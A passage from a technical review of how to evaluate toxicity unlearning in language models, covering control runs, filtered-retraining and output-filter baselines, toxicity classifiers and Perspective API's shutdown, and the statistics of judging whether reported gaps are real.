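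The experiment doesn't transfer directly to toxicity. A paraphrase keeps the facts in a biology article, but a rewriter told to make an insult clearer might also make it politer. Experimenters can instead rewrite the forget set to remove the toxicity on purpose, and use the result as a control. They could take existing pairs from ParaDetox, which matches toxic sentences with neutral versions and was the source of Atil and colleagues' toxic examples, or from the paired dataset used to test REPO.

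The control would run the full method with the neutral half as the forget set and everything else unchanged. If toxicity fell as far as before, the original result would have come from moving away from those topics or that style of writing, or from general damage to the model. However, pushing a model away from polite text could make it ruder, which would exaggerate the benefit of the toxic examples. A second run with unrelated web text as the forget set would help detect this.

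### Random and learned directions inside the network

RMU's random direction differs from a random weight vector because the forget set still determines the text on which training disrupts the model's activations. RMU therefore uses information about which text is toxic, but not about how the model represents toxicity.

Atil and colleagues provide the closest comparison with a learned direction. Their RMU variant reduced toxicity by 2–3%, while their probe-based directions reduced it by 6–24%. Standard RMU did little better than the variant. It left Qwen2.5-7B's combined score for low toxicity and general ability unchanged at 0.43 and slightly lowered the scores of the other three models, whereas the probe-based method raised all four.

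Other results for RMU are mixed. When Xie and colleagues ran it on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, toxicity fell from 0.731 to 0.701 and perplexity barely changed. Pushing activations hard enough in a random direction can lower a toxicity score much further, as RMU did on GPT-2 small in the REPO comparison, but there the score fell because RMU had ruined the model's writing.

The gap between the RMU variant and the probe-based method doesn't isolate the value of a learned direction, because other parts of the objective changed too. RMU moves the activations of every token towards a target. The probe-based loss uses only the last token of each text and penalises the part of its activation that points along the toxicity direction:

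$$\sum_{i}\left(h_i\cdot w_i\right)^2,$$

where hᵢ is the activation at layer i and wᵢ is the direction that the probe found there. The sum covers nine layers, so the number of layers could also explain some of the improvement.

A cleaner test would keep this loss and all nine layers but replace each wᵢ with a random direction of the same length. This control has the same weakness as a random weight vector, because the squared loss would usually start close to zero and training would change the model little. Llama3.1-8B has 4,096 activation values per token at each layer, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given activation.

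A harder test would be to train the probes on the same texts with the toxic and non-toxic labels shuffled. The resulting directions would reflect real variation in the activations, but not toxicity. If they lowered toxicity as much as the original ones at equal perplexity, the original method's success would not depend on having found a toxicity direction.

### Choosing the weights at random

Some methods apply the target objective only to selected weights. Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, score each weight by

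$$\frac{|\text{forget-set gradient}|}{|\text{retained-data gradient}|+\epsilon}$$

and edit those with the highest scores, which should affect the forget set most and the retained data least. Their full method adds noise to these weights before training. They also ran the selection step without noise and compared it with a random selection, which tests whether the scoring contributes anything beyond leaving some weights alone.

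The table gives accuracy on key facts about invented authors and on cybersecurity exam questions. Lower accuracy is better for forgotten material, and higher accuracy is better for retained material. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retained data.

| Task and method | Forgotten: scored weights | Forgotten: random weights | Retained: scored weights | Retained: random weights |
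|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, training on refusals | 1.6% | 2.7% | 93.3% | 86.6% |
| Authors, gradient difference | 57.0% | 39.5% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| Authors, NPO | 7.0% | 11.0% | 30.0% | 33.0% |
| Cybersecurity, NPO | 28.0% | 34.0% | 57.0% | 58.0% |
| Cybersecurity, gradient difference | 26.1% | 26.1% | 58.2% | 57.7% |

Scoring the weights led to both more forgetting and more retention only in the first row. In the next three rows, one selection led to more forgetting and the other to more retention, and in the last row the two were almost equal. Much of the unlearning evidently came from the loss and the data, regardless of which weights the researchers allowed to change.

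Random selection was also a hard baseline to beat, because in the author tests the researchers chose the share of weights to edit from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. At 80%, a random selection contains about four-fifths of the highest-scoring weights, so the two runs edit mostly the same weights. A comparison at 1% or 5% would be a better test of the scoring.

For toxicity, Anjarlekar and Pombra show how the models continued one abusive prompt. The model with randomly selected weights began with an insult, as the original model did, while the model with scored weights produced a string of muddled refusals. A single prompt is only anecdotal evidence, and the refusals come partly from the training data, which included refusals as example answers.

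### Keeping the objective and changing the edit

A target objective can alter a model in several ways, and the mechanism can affect the result as much as the objective does. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, applied nearly the same objective to GPT-2 Small through two mechanisms. The objective was

$$L_{\text{ordinary}}-\alpha\,L_{\text{toxic}},$$

where the first term is cross-entropy on 10,000 samples of web text and the second is cross-entropy on highly toxic posts from the forum 4chan. In one run, they fine-tuned the weights as usual and stopped early to avoid overfitting. In the others, they froze the weights and learned which of 11,611 connections between the model's components to cut.

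Each connection began with a strength of 1. Training could lower that strength towards 0, and a penalty kept the number of cuts small. After training, the researchers cut the weakened connections completely. One version cut 12 connections and replaced their signals with zero. Another cut 84 and replaced each signal with its average value.

| GPT-2 Small | Toxicity after toxic prompts | Loss on web text | Loss on web text placed after toxic text |
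|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.453 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.015 | 15.29 | 18.42 |
| Negated toxic vector | 0.351 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Fine-tuning on the objective | 0.009 | 4.24 | 7.40 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 4.18 | 4.52 |

Fine-tuning lowered toxicity by 98%, while cutting 12 connections with the same α (0.2) lowered it by 28%. The objective alone can't account for this difference. The version with 84 cuts is a less exact comparison because its α was 0.15.

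Fine-tuning made the model much worse at predicting ordinary web text that followed toxic text. Its loss on that kind of web text rose from 4.62 to 7.40 when toxic text came first, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 100 to 1,640. A perplexity test on neutral text alone would have missed this, because there the fine-tuned model's loss was slightly lower than the starting model's and fine-tuning looked much better than the cuts. The model had apparently learned to stop making sense once it saw toxic text, which would help to explain its toxicity score of 0.009.

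The retained data still helped the fine-tuned model a great deal. Gradient ascent without that data reached nearly the same toxicity, but its loss on web text was 15.29, worse than the 10.8 expected from uniform guessing.

In the model with 84 cuts, average loss on unseen toxic text fell slightly, from 4.95 to 4.90, although the target objective was supposed to raise it. Its output still became less toxic, so the drop in toxicity may have come from the web-text term or from the cuts themselves. A run that learned its cuts with α set to zero and a run that made 84 cuts at random would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues include neither in their comparison.

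## Comparing with filtered retraining and output filters

The control runs described so far all start from a model already trained on toxic text. Filtered retraining instead trains a new model on data without that text, which indicates how toxic a model would be if it had never been trained on it. An output filter screens the outputs of an unchanged model, which shows how far toxicity can fall without unlearning.

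### Retain models and retained-data-only runs

Many unlearning papers compare their results with a "retain model", which is easy to confuse with a training run that uses only retained data. In the TOFU benchmark, Maini and colleagues use the term for a model they fine-tuned only on data about the invented authors it should retain. The NeurIPS 2023 unlearning challenge called its equivalent "retrained" because its models were trained from scratch.

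| Model | Starts from | Has it learned from the forget set? |
|---|---|---|
| Retained-data-only run | The starting model | Yes |
| TOFU's retain model | A pretrained model that knows none of the authors | No |
| Filtered-retraining reference | Random weights | Only from text the filter missed |

"Trained only on retained data" describes all three, so a reader has to check where the training began.

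The retain model is the ideal comparison for TOFU because the authors in its questions are fictional, so a model trained without their question-and-answer pairs could have no information about them. Maini and colleagues measure the probability a model assigns to wrong answers about those authors relative to a correct one, then test statistically whether the unlearned model's ratios differ from the retain model's. An unlearned model can fail by forgetting too little or too much.

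No complete list of toxic documents exists, so a model retrained on filtered data only approximates one trained without toxic text. The experimenter uses a classifier to choose which documents to remove, and each threshold produces a different reference model. A lenient threshold leaves insults in the data, while a strict one also removes harmless text. Maini and colleagues treat unlearning bad behaviour as a separate problem that TOFU does not cover.

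### Retraining on filtered web text

The clearest filtered-retraining experiment on toxicity is by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and three more from scratch on filtered versions of it. Each version excluded documents that Perspective API scored above a threshold. All four models trained for 300,000 steps.

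They also put an output filter on the unfiltered model. The filter sampled up to four continuations and returned the first that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. They scored the results with Perspective, a separate classifier.

The toxicity columns show the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. The last two columns show cross-entropy on Wikipedia articles and on the C4 documents that Perspective scored 0.5 or higher.

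| Model | Documents kept | After toxic prompts | After harmless prompts | Loss on WikiText-103 | Loss on toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 2.87 | 2.62 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.93 | 3.16 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 2.97 | 3.28 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 3.14 | 3.52 |
| Unfiltered, with output filter | 100% | 0.31 | 0.05 | – | – |
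| Threshold 0.05, with output filter | 22% | 0.08 | 0.01 | – | – |

Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or higher, the usual threshold for toxicity, and even the mildest filter removed 25 times that many. The model trained on the remaining documents still wrote something toxic after 63% of toxic prompts. GPT-2's training data had about seven times C4's share of toxic documents, yet its score after toxic prompts was almost the same, at 0.88. Models seem to produce toxic text after toxic prompts even when they have seen fairly little of it in training.

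The figure of 0.41 is the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, so the risk for any single continuation is much lower. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, about 2% of individual continuations would be toxic, compared with 8% for the unfiltered model.

The output filter's lead over the strictest training filter depended on text length. The figures in the table come from 20-token continuations, which can end mid-word and cause classifier errors. When Welbl and colleagues allowed 100 tokens and cut each text at the end of a sentence, the strictest training filter scored 0.24 and the output filter 0.29.

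Strict filtering made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss on WikiText-103 rose from 2.87 to 3.14, which is a 31% rise in perplexity, and on C4 it did about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The mildest filter raised perplexity by only 6% and left accuracy at 48.5%, and it achieved about half of the strictest filter's reduction in toxicity after toxic prompts.

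Welbl and colleagues had at least three people judge each of 300 continuations per model. The raters confirmed that the interventions lowered toxicity, but among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, they found far fewer toxic ones than would be expected from the scores. This gap grew as the interventions became stronger. After the strongest interventions, raters judged most of these high-scoring texts non-toxic, including a description of a beer that scored 0.90. The filtered models therefore probably produce toxic text less often than the rates in the table indicate.

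### Why zero is the wrong target for removal

Even with that correction, these results give no reason to expect zero toxicity from a model trained without toxic documents. If an unlearned model never responds to a toxic prompt with abuse, unlearning has probably reduced its toxicity more than removing the data would have.

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes imitating a retrained model, which suits privacy requests, from reducing performance on the forget set as far as possible, which suits offensive content. A researcher who chooses the second goal can report a very low toxicity score as a success, but the score isn't evidence that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data.

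The strictest filter raised the loss on toxic documents by 0.9, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.5. REPO raised perplexity roughly fourfold on GPT-2 small, which is not far from that, but RMU raised it more than a hundredfold. Even allowing for the different models and texts, lack of exposure to toxic text would not explain RMU's increase.

### Simulations with an exact reference

Researchers can get an exact reference model by adding the unwanted data themselves during fine-tuning, then repeating only that stage without it. In *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated this with Llama-3-8B and the harmful and harmless answers in PKU-SafeRLHF.

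| Llama-3-8B | Harmful answers | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all the data | 79.2% | 0.095 |
| Fine-tuned again on retained data only | 53.9% | 0.058 |
| After their unlearning method | 3.5% | 0.007 |

Pan and colleagues conclude from the 53.9% that unlearning has to push actively against harmful text. That is right if the aim is a safe model, but if the aim is to undo the effect of the harmful fine-tuning examples, 53.9% is the correct result and their method overshot it by 50 points. Most of the harmful behaviour would then have come from somewhere other than the forget set, such as pretraining.

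This reading assumes that the second model started from the pretrained Llama. Pan and colleagues describe it as fine-tuned "from scratch", which suggests it did. If they continued from the harmful model instead, the 53.9% is the result of fine-tuning that model further on only the retained data.

Cheng and colleagues report both kinds of model for the same retained data, so their results show how much the starting point matters. In their language task, they deliberately labelled all the toxic sentences about LGBTQ people in ToxiGen as normal, then trained a RoBERTa classifier on the dataset. Those sentences were the forget set, and unlearning was meant to stop the classifier from calling them normal. In the two image tasks, the classifier had to forget one kind of object within a broader class, such as aquarium fish within "fish". The table shows how often each model still gave the forget-set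 examples the label it was supposed to forget.

| Task | Before unlearning | Fine-tuned on retained data | Retrained without the forget set | Their unlearning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 100.0% | 76.7% | 38.4% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet images | 99.5% | 90.7% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| ToxiGen sentences | 85.1% | 50.0% | 8.6% | 12.0% |

Fine-tuning on the retained data left far more of the unwanted behaviour than retraining did, so neither result can stand in for the other.

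The retrained models' results depended on what they learned from the remaining data. The image model still recognised 38% of the aquarium fish as fish, presumably because it had learned from four other kinds of fish. The language model had seen correctly labelled abuse of other groups, which would help it recognise abuse of LGBTQ people. On ToxiGen, Cheng and colleagues' method forgot slightly less than retraining, although they write that it consistently forgets more. The ToxiGen model only classifies sentences, so the result doesn't show how often a retrained model would write abuse.

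### Making a filtered reference fair

Removing documents also makes the dataset smaller, which can change a model by itself. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered training data for open-weight models, trained its filtered models on 550 billion tokens, as many as the unfiltered one. Researchers could also train a control model after removing an equal number of random non-toxic documents instead.

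Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, added a gender-swapped copy of every gendered sentence to a small training set. As a control, they trained a second model with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences instead. The control model lost as much performance, but its social bias fell only slightly, so most of the benefit came from the swapping rather than the extra text. Each run took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with 500 for a standard BERT model, which makes such controls practical. However, they did not test these models on writing toxic text.

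In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) held the clean data constant and added posts from 4chan until these made up as much as a quarter of the training data. They trained each version of Olmo-1B twice with different random seeds. More toxic data made the model more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to suppress by steering the model's activations. The models trained with 4chan data were also better at telling toxic from non-toxic text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) likewise found that heavy toxicity filtering weakened this ability. A filtered model is therefore a useful reference for measuring the effect of toxic data, but not necessarily the best starting point for a safe product.

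Filtering individual tokens might give a more precise reference than dropping whole documents, since a single insult can appear on an otherwise useful page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that token filtering removed medical abilities as effectively as document filtering, with less harm to other abilities. This result may not hold for toxicity, because toxicity is less tied to a subject.

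### Influence-guided training

Toxicity classifiers pick out documents that look toxic, which may not be the ones that make a model toxic. Influence functions directly estimate a document's effect on the model, by calculating how the model's output would change if that document had slightly more weight in training. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) began by using them to find and remove the most influential documents, then retrained Pythia-160M. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% and raised perplexity by 21%.

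Their improved method scores each token by

$$S=-(g_{\text{toxic}}-g_{\text{safe}})^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell,$$

where the two g terms are average gradients for the log-probability of toxic and harmless continuations, H describes the curvature of the training loss, and ℓ is the loss on that token. Subtracting the harmless gradient stops common words such as "the" from scoring highly. The method then selects about 2% of the training tokens and trains the model from scratch with the loss

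$$-\sum_{\text{other tokens}}\log p+\lambda\sum_{\text{selected tokens}}\log p.$$

The second sum is gradient ascent, so IF-Guide combines a target objective with ordinary training from the first step. Its result therefore does not estimate the effect of removing the data. Setting λ to zero would give the corresponding filtered run, in which the selected tokens remain in the context but the model is not trained to predict them.

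Coalson and colleagues also trained models on filtered data, replacing the removed examples with clean text. Their toxicity filter used Detoxify, the same classifier that scored the results, which gave the filter an advantage. They also compared against RAD, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a second model to steer each word choice away from toxicity. The table shows the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25.

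| Pythia-1B | After toxic prompts | After harmless prompts | Perplexity on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.848 | 0.335 | 18.7 |
| Filtered by word list | 0.637 | 0.260 | 18.5 |
| Filtered by toxicity score | 0.513 | 0.201 | 18.6 |
| RAD | 0.254 | 0.022 | – |
| IF-Guide | 0.101 | 0.029 | 22.2 |
| IF-Guide with RAD | 0.037 | 0.003 | – |

With the toxicity filter, the study's four main models still had toxicity scores of 0.43 to 0.51 after toxic prompts. This is close to the range Welbl and colleagues found, despite the different models, data and classifier. Filtering didn't raise perplexity in this study, but the perplexity test contained only non-toxic text, which the filtered models had seen more of in training.

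An experiment on the models' activations suggests that IF-Guide suppresses toxicity at least partly by an active mechanism. Coalson and colleagues found the direction in the final layer that separates toxic from non-toxic prompts and pushed the activations both ways along it. Pushing one way had no effect on the IF-Guide model, but the other way made it write toxic text for every prompt. A model that had never learned to write toxic text would be unlikely to respond like that.

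The same loss also works as an unlearning method for finished models. After up to 800 million more tokens of training, it cut the chance of toxic output by a factor of 3.9 to 10.8. The largest improvements came in Pythia-2.8B and 12B, the two models that were originally trained on a different corpus. The ordinary text was also new to them, so a run on retained data alone would be especially informative.

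### When an output filter is a fair rival

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, found that prompting and filtering could match fine-tuning on unlearning tests, and they recommend both as baselines. An output filter is a fair baseline when users reach the model only through a service whose operator controls the filter. The operator cares about the text users receive, the delay and the cost. Generating four continuations instead of one can take up to four times as much computation.

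The comparison also depends on what the filter does with text it rejects. The baseline in *GUARD* (2025) replaces it with "I'm not sure", which will score close to zero for toxicity however unhelpful it is. Welbl and colleagues used a filter that always returned a continuation, so its toxicity score is easier to compare with an unlearned model's. Researchers who use fixed replies should report how often those replies appear, including after harmless prompts.

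A filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is not an equivalent baseline when the developer plans to release the weights or claims that the model itself has changed. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) added a module that checks each draft answer and rewrites any that reveal a fact meant to be forgotten. They tested it on facts about the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. On indirect questions, the module reduced leaks by 69%, compared with 7% for RMU, although the original weights still held every fact.

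Perplexity can't settle the comparison, because it barely registers a filter. Suppose a filter accepts a rejected text with a small probability ε, so that it never loops forever. Welbl and colleagues prove that the filtered system gives any text x at least ε times its original probability, so for a text of n tokens,

$$\text{increase in loss per token}\le\frac{-\ln\varepsilon}{n}.$$

If ε is one in a hundred million and the text is 500 tokens long, the limit is 0.037, which is a rise in perplexity of less than 4%. This limit applies even to a filter that rejects every mention of women.

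If a service will use an output filter anyway, the useful test is to apply it to both the starting model and the unlearned one. If the two are then equally toxic, unlearning has added nothing that the service's users would notice. Welbl and colleagues ran the equivalent test for training-data filtering and found that it still reduced toxicity. With the output filter on both models, the probability of toxic text after a toxic prompt was 0.31 for the model trained without data filtering and 0.08 for the one trained on the most strictly filtered data.

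## Scoring toxicity and judging whether a difference is real

A toxicity figure depends on the prompts, the number of continuations the model writes, the classifier that scores them and the method of summarising the scores. Each choice can create or hide a gap of a few points, and some published gaps between an unlearning method and its controls are no bigger than that.

### Prompts

Most studies take their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which contains about 100,000 web sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Gehman and colleagues picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective API's toxicity scale, so toxic sentences are far more common in the dataset than on the web. Its "challenging" subset has 1,199 prompts intended to draw toxic text from language models.

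Differences between models are hard to detect with prompts that rarely lead to toxic text. With the output filter on, all four models that Welbl and colleagues trained had a 0.01 chance of producing a toxic text in 25 tries when they wrote without a prompt. After toxic prompts, the chances ranged from 0.08 to 0.31.

Testing a method on prompts from the same source as the forget set can make it look better than it is. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues measured average toxicity on prompts from their unlearning dataset and on the challenging subset.

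| GPT-2 Medium | Unlearning dataset | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.281 | 0.513 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 0.332 |
| NPO | 0.143 | 0.230 |
| DPO | 0.144 | 0.224 |
| REPO | 0.116 | 0.206 |

Circuit Breakers, a method that alters the model's activations, beat NPO and DPO on the familiar prompts but did much worse than both on the others. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *The Erasure Illusion*, where they generated text that a model could have learned from the forget set but that did not closely resemble it. Standard unlearning measures disagreed between the forget set and the generated text in 61.1% of cases, mostly showing less successful unlearning on the generated text. One of the three forget sets consisted of toxic comments, but the measures tested how readily a model could predict or reproduce text, not how toxic its own writing was.

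### Samples and summaries

Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of continuation j for prompt i, with n prompts and k continuations of each. Three summaries are common:

$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}s_{ij},\qquad \text{toxic share}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf 1[s_{ij}>0.5],\qquad \text{expected maximum}=\frac1n\sum_i\max_j s_{ij}.$$

The expected maximum measures how toxic the worst of a set of continuations, usually 25, is likely to be. It is closely related to the chance that at least one of them is toxic, but the two measures can give different impressions of the same texts. Welbl and colleagues' strictest training filter lowered the expected maximum after toxic prompts from 0.72 to 0.47, a fall of 35%, while the chance of at least one toxic text fell by 53%.

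Summaries based on the worst of 25 continuations also become less sensitive when toxicity is high. If the share of toxic continuations halves from 20% to 10% for every prompt, the chance that at least one of 25 is toxic falls only from 99.6% to 92.8%. If the share halves from 2% to 1%, the chance falls from 40% to 22%. On the challenging subset, the mean or the toxic share is therefore more likely to show a difference between two fairly toxic models.

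The number of samples per prompt has to match too. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, uses five continuations per prompt. If 5% of a model's continuations are toxic, it has a 23% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in five tries and a 72% chance in 25.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of an input, roughly 125 tokens, so longer samples may be only partly scored. Experimenters should score the continuation without its prompt, because a toxic prompt would raise the score of every run.

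### Three classifiers

The probability that a text with a given Perspective score is toxic depends on how common toxic texts are in the sample. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the service, scaled the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. In such a dataset, a well-calibrated score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the text is toxic, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of a model's texts are toxic, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 0.05/0.95, which lowers the probability to about 17%. This would help explain why Welbl and colleagues' human raters judged fewer high-scoring texts toxic as the interventions grew stronger.

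Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, compared Perspective with classifiers they had fine-tuned on their own dataset, TRuST. The test used 982 texts labelled by trained students. The last column below is calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Toxic texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on TRuST | 79% | 79% | about 21% |
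| RoBERTa, trained on TRuST | 79% | 82% | about 23% |
| Perspective, cut-off at 0.20 | 50% | 77% | about 75% |

Labelling every text harmless would have been correct 53% of the time, so Perspective did very badly. The comparison favours the other two, though, because they were trained on texts labelled by the same students. Nearly two-thirds of the test texts also concern a social group, and Perspective tends to flag harmless sentences just because they mention one. The students often disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

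The test does not include Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative. Its developers trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects the same definition of toxicity as Perspective. Their documentation warns that it treats profanity as toxic regardless of the author's intent. Its advantage is that a saved copy of the model will always give the same scores.

Classifier errors shrink real gaps. Suppose a classifier catches a share r of toxic texts and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If a share p of a model's texts is toxic, the measured share is

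$$f+(r-f)\,p.$$

Subtracting one run's score from another's cancels the false alarms but leaves the real gap multiplied by r − f. On texts like those in the TRuST test, a real gap of 10 points would appear as about 6 points with the BERT classifier and would almost vanish with Perspective. If unlearning changes the kind of harmless text the model writes, f differs between the runs and the false alarms no longer cancel.

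### Old baselines and the closure of Perspective

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Existing users can score texts until then, but Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February and offers no help with migration.

Old Perspective scores were unreliable baselines even before the announcement, because Jigsaw retrained the model without always telling users. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored by September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The average score for the same prompts had fallen from 0.29 to 0.19. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives 49%. An experimenter who took $T_0$ from a 2020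 paper and scored an unlearned model in 2023 would have counted some of this change in scoring as detoxification.

The updates affected some models more than others. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved texts of HELM's 37 models, the toxic share changed for 13 of them, and one model rose from 35th place to 23rd. They also rescored several detoxification methods. DAPT, which trains only on non-toxic text, looked less toxic relative to the others than it had when first published. Lu and colleagues reused existing scores for DAPT, so their estimate of Quark's lead over DAPT may depend partly on when each set of texts was scored.

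Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, but the archive cannot provide scores for new text from newly trained models. Anyone with an unfinished Perspective comparison should score all the runs together before Perspective closes, and keep the generated texts so that an open classifier can rescore them later. From 2027, a published Perspective score cannot serve as the baseline for a new run.

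### When the judge also shaped the training

If the same classifier selects the retained data, supplies the training signal and scores the result, its errors can make unlearning look more successful than it was. For example, Perspective tends to give high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in African-American English. Selecting retained text by these scores removes sentences in that dialect, and training makes the model less likely to write them. Measured toxicity then falls even if the model is as insulting as before.

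Which term's contribution is overstated depends on where the classifier was used. If it selected the retained data and the retained-data term is cross-entropy, its errors lower both $T_R$ and $T_{FR}$, which exaggerates the retained-data term's contribution. If it selected the forget set or supplied a reward, its errors lower the scores only of runs with the target objective, so $T_R-T_{FR}$ is too large.

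The latter risk applies to the toxicity experiment by Atil and colleagues. Their probes learned the toxicity directions from TRuST's human-labelled training texts, and their judge was the BERT classifier trained on TRuST. RMU did not use those labels, so some of the new method's lead could come from quirks shared by the probes and the judge. Yao and colleagues also used a judge trained on the dataset that supplied their forget set. They present this overlap as a reason to expect accurate judgements, but it also means that the judge is best at recognising the kind of answer the target objective suppressed.

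Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues call REPO "detector-agnostic" because its loss does not use Perspective. This avoids training the model directly on the scores used to evaluate it. But a toxicity probe guided the generation of the toxic examples, so any errors it shares with Perspective could still favour REPO.

A second toxicity classifier is a useful check only if it was trained on different labels. Switching from Perspective to Detoxify keeps much of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. If $T_R-T_{FR}$ shrinks sharply under an independent classifier, the original classifier's errors may have inflated the difference. Human ratings of a sample from each run can settle whether they did.

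### Sampling error

Two runs of the same model would rarely produce exactly the same number of toxic texts. For toxic shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ from $n_1$ and $n_2$ independent texts, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard errors in about one comparison in twenty. The table applies the formula to the task-vector study by Ilharco and colleagues and to Yao and colleagues' book-trained control. Ilharco and colleagues used 1,000 generations per model and didn't report a different number for the smaller models.

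| Comparison | Toxic or harmful share | Texts per run | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large: start, negated vector | 4.8%, 0.8% | 1,000 | 0.73 points | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 Large: start, non-toxic training | 4.8%, 1.8% | 1,000 | 0.80 points | 3.8 |
| GPT-2 Large: non-toxic training, negated vector | 1.8%, 0.8% | 1,000 | 0.51 points | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 Small: start, negated vector | 3.7%, 2.5% | 1,000 | 0.77 points | 1.5 |
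| GPT-2 Small: random vector, negated vector | 3.2%, 2.5% | 1,000 | 0.74 points | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 7B: start, training on books | 54%, 51% | 200 | 5.0 points | 0.6 |

On GPT-2 Large, using the negated vector and training on non-toxic comments both clearly lowered toxicity, but the negated vector's advantage is borderline. The model with the negated vector produced 8 toxic texts, and the model trained on non-toxic comments produced 18. If the two models were equally toxic, 26 toxic texts would split at least that unevenly 7.6% of the time. On the reported figures, training on non-toxic comments achieved three-quarters of the negated vector's reduction in toxicity, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to all of it.

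The data for GPT-2 Small do not even establish that the negated vector improved on the starting model. An experimenter would need about 8,900 texts per run to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 3.2% and 2.5%. Detecting a gap between 54% and 51% would take about 4,300, so Yao and colleagues' 200 prompts were too few to show whether books made Llama 2 slightly less harmful.

The drop in REPO's retained-data control, from 0.512 to 0.445 on 1,199 prompts, is better supported. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues don't report how much individual scores varied, but scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.5. Even at 0.5, the drop would be 3.3 standard errors.

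Extra continuations of the same prompt add less information than their number suggests, because a provocative prompt tends to raise all of them. If ρ is the correlation between continuations of one prompt, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

If the scores of continuations from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, then 25 continuations for each of 1,199 prompts, almost 30,000 texts in all, provide about as much information as 5,200 independent texts. Resampling prompts together with all their continuations gives a valid error estimate for any of the summaries, including the expected maximum.

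When a gain is divided into two parts, their errors are also linked. If $T_R$ is too low by chance, the retained-data term is too high and the target objective's contribution is too low by the same amount. When the runs have similar errors, the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times that of either contribution.

### Paired tests and training seeds

When two runs answer the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt removes much of the variation between easy and provocative prompts. For yes-or-no judgements, McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the runs disagree. If b prompts draw a toxic answer only from the control and c only from the full method,

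$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

Yao and colleagues' figures for Llama 2 correspond to 108 harmful answers before training and 102 after. If the models disagreed on only six prompts, all in the trained model's favour, equal models would produce such a result 3% of the time. If they disagreed on 90 prompts, with 48 favouring the trained model and 42 the original, z would be 0.6. The paper reports only totals, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

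To compare average scores, the experimenter subtracts one run's score from the other's on each prompt and calculates the standard error of the mean difference. If the two runs' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, pairing them this way halves the number of prompts needed for the same precision.

These tests can show that two particular trained models differ, but not that one method would beat another if the experimenter trained both again. Each training run depends on a random seed, which sets such things as the order of the examples and RMU's random direction. With m training runs of each method, the variance of the gap is

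$$\frac{2\left(\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2+\sigma_{\text{text}}^2\right)}{m},$$

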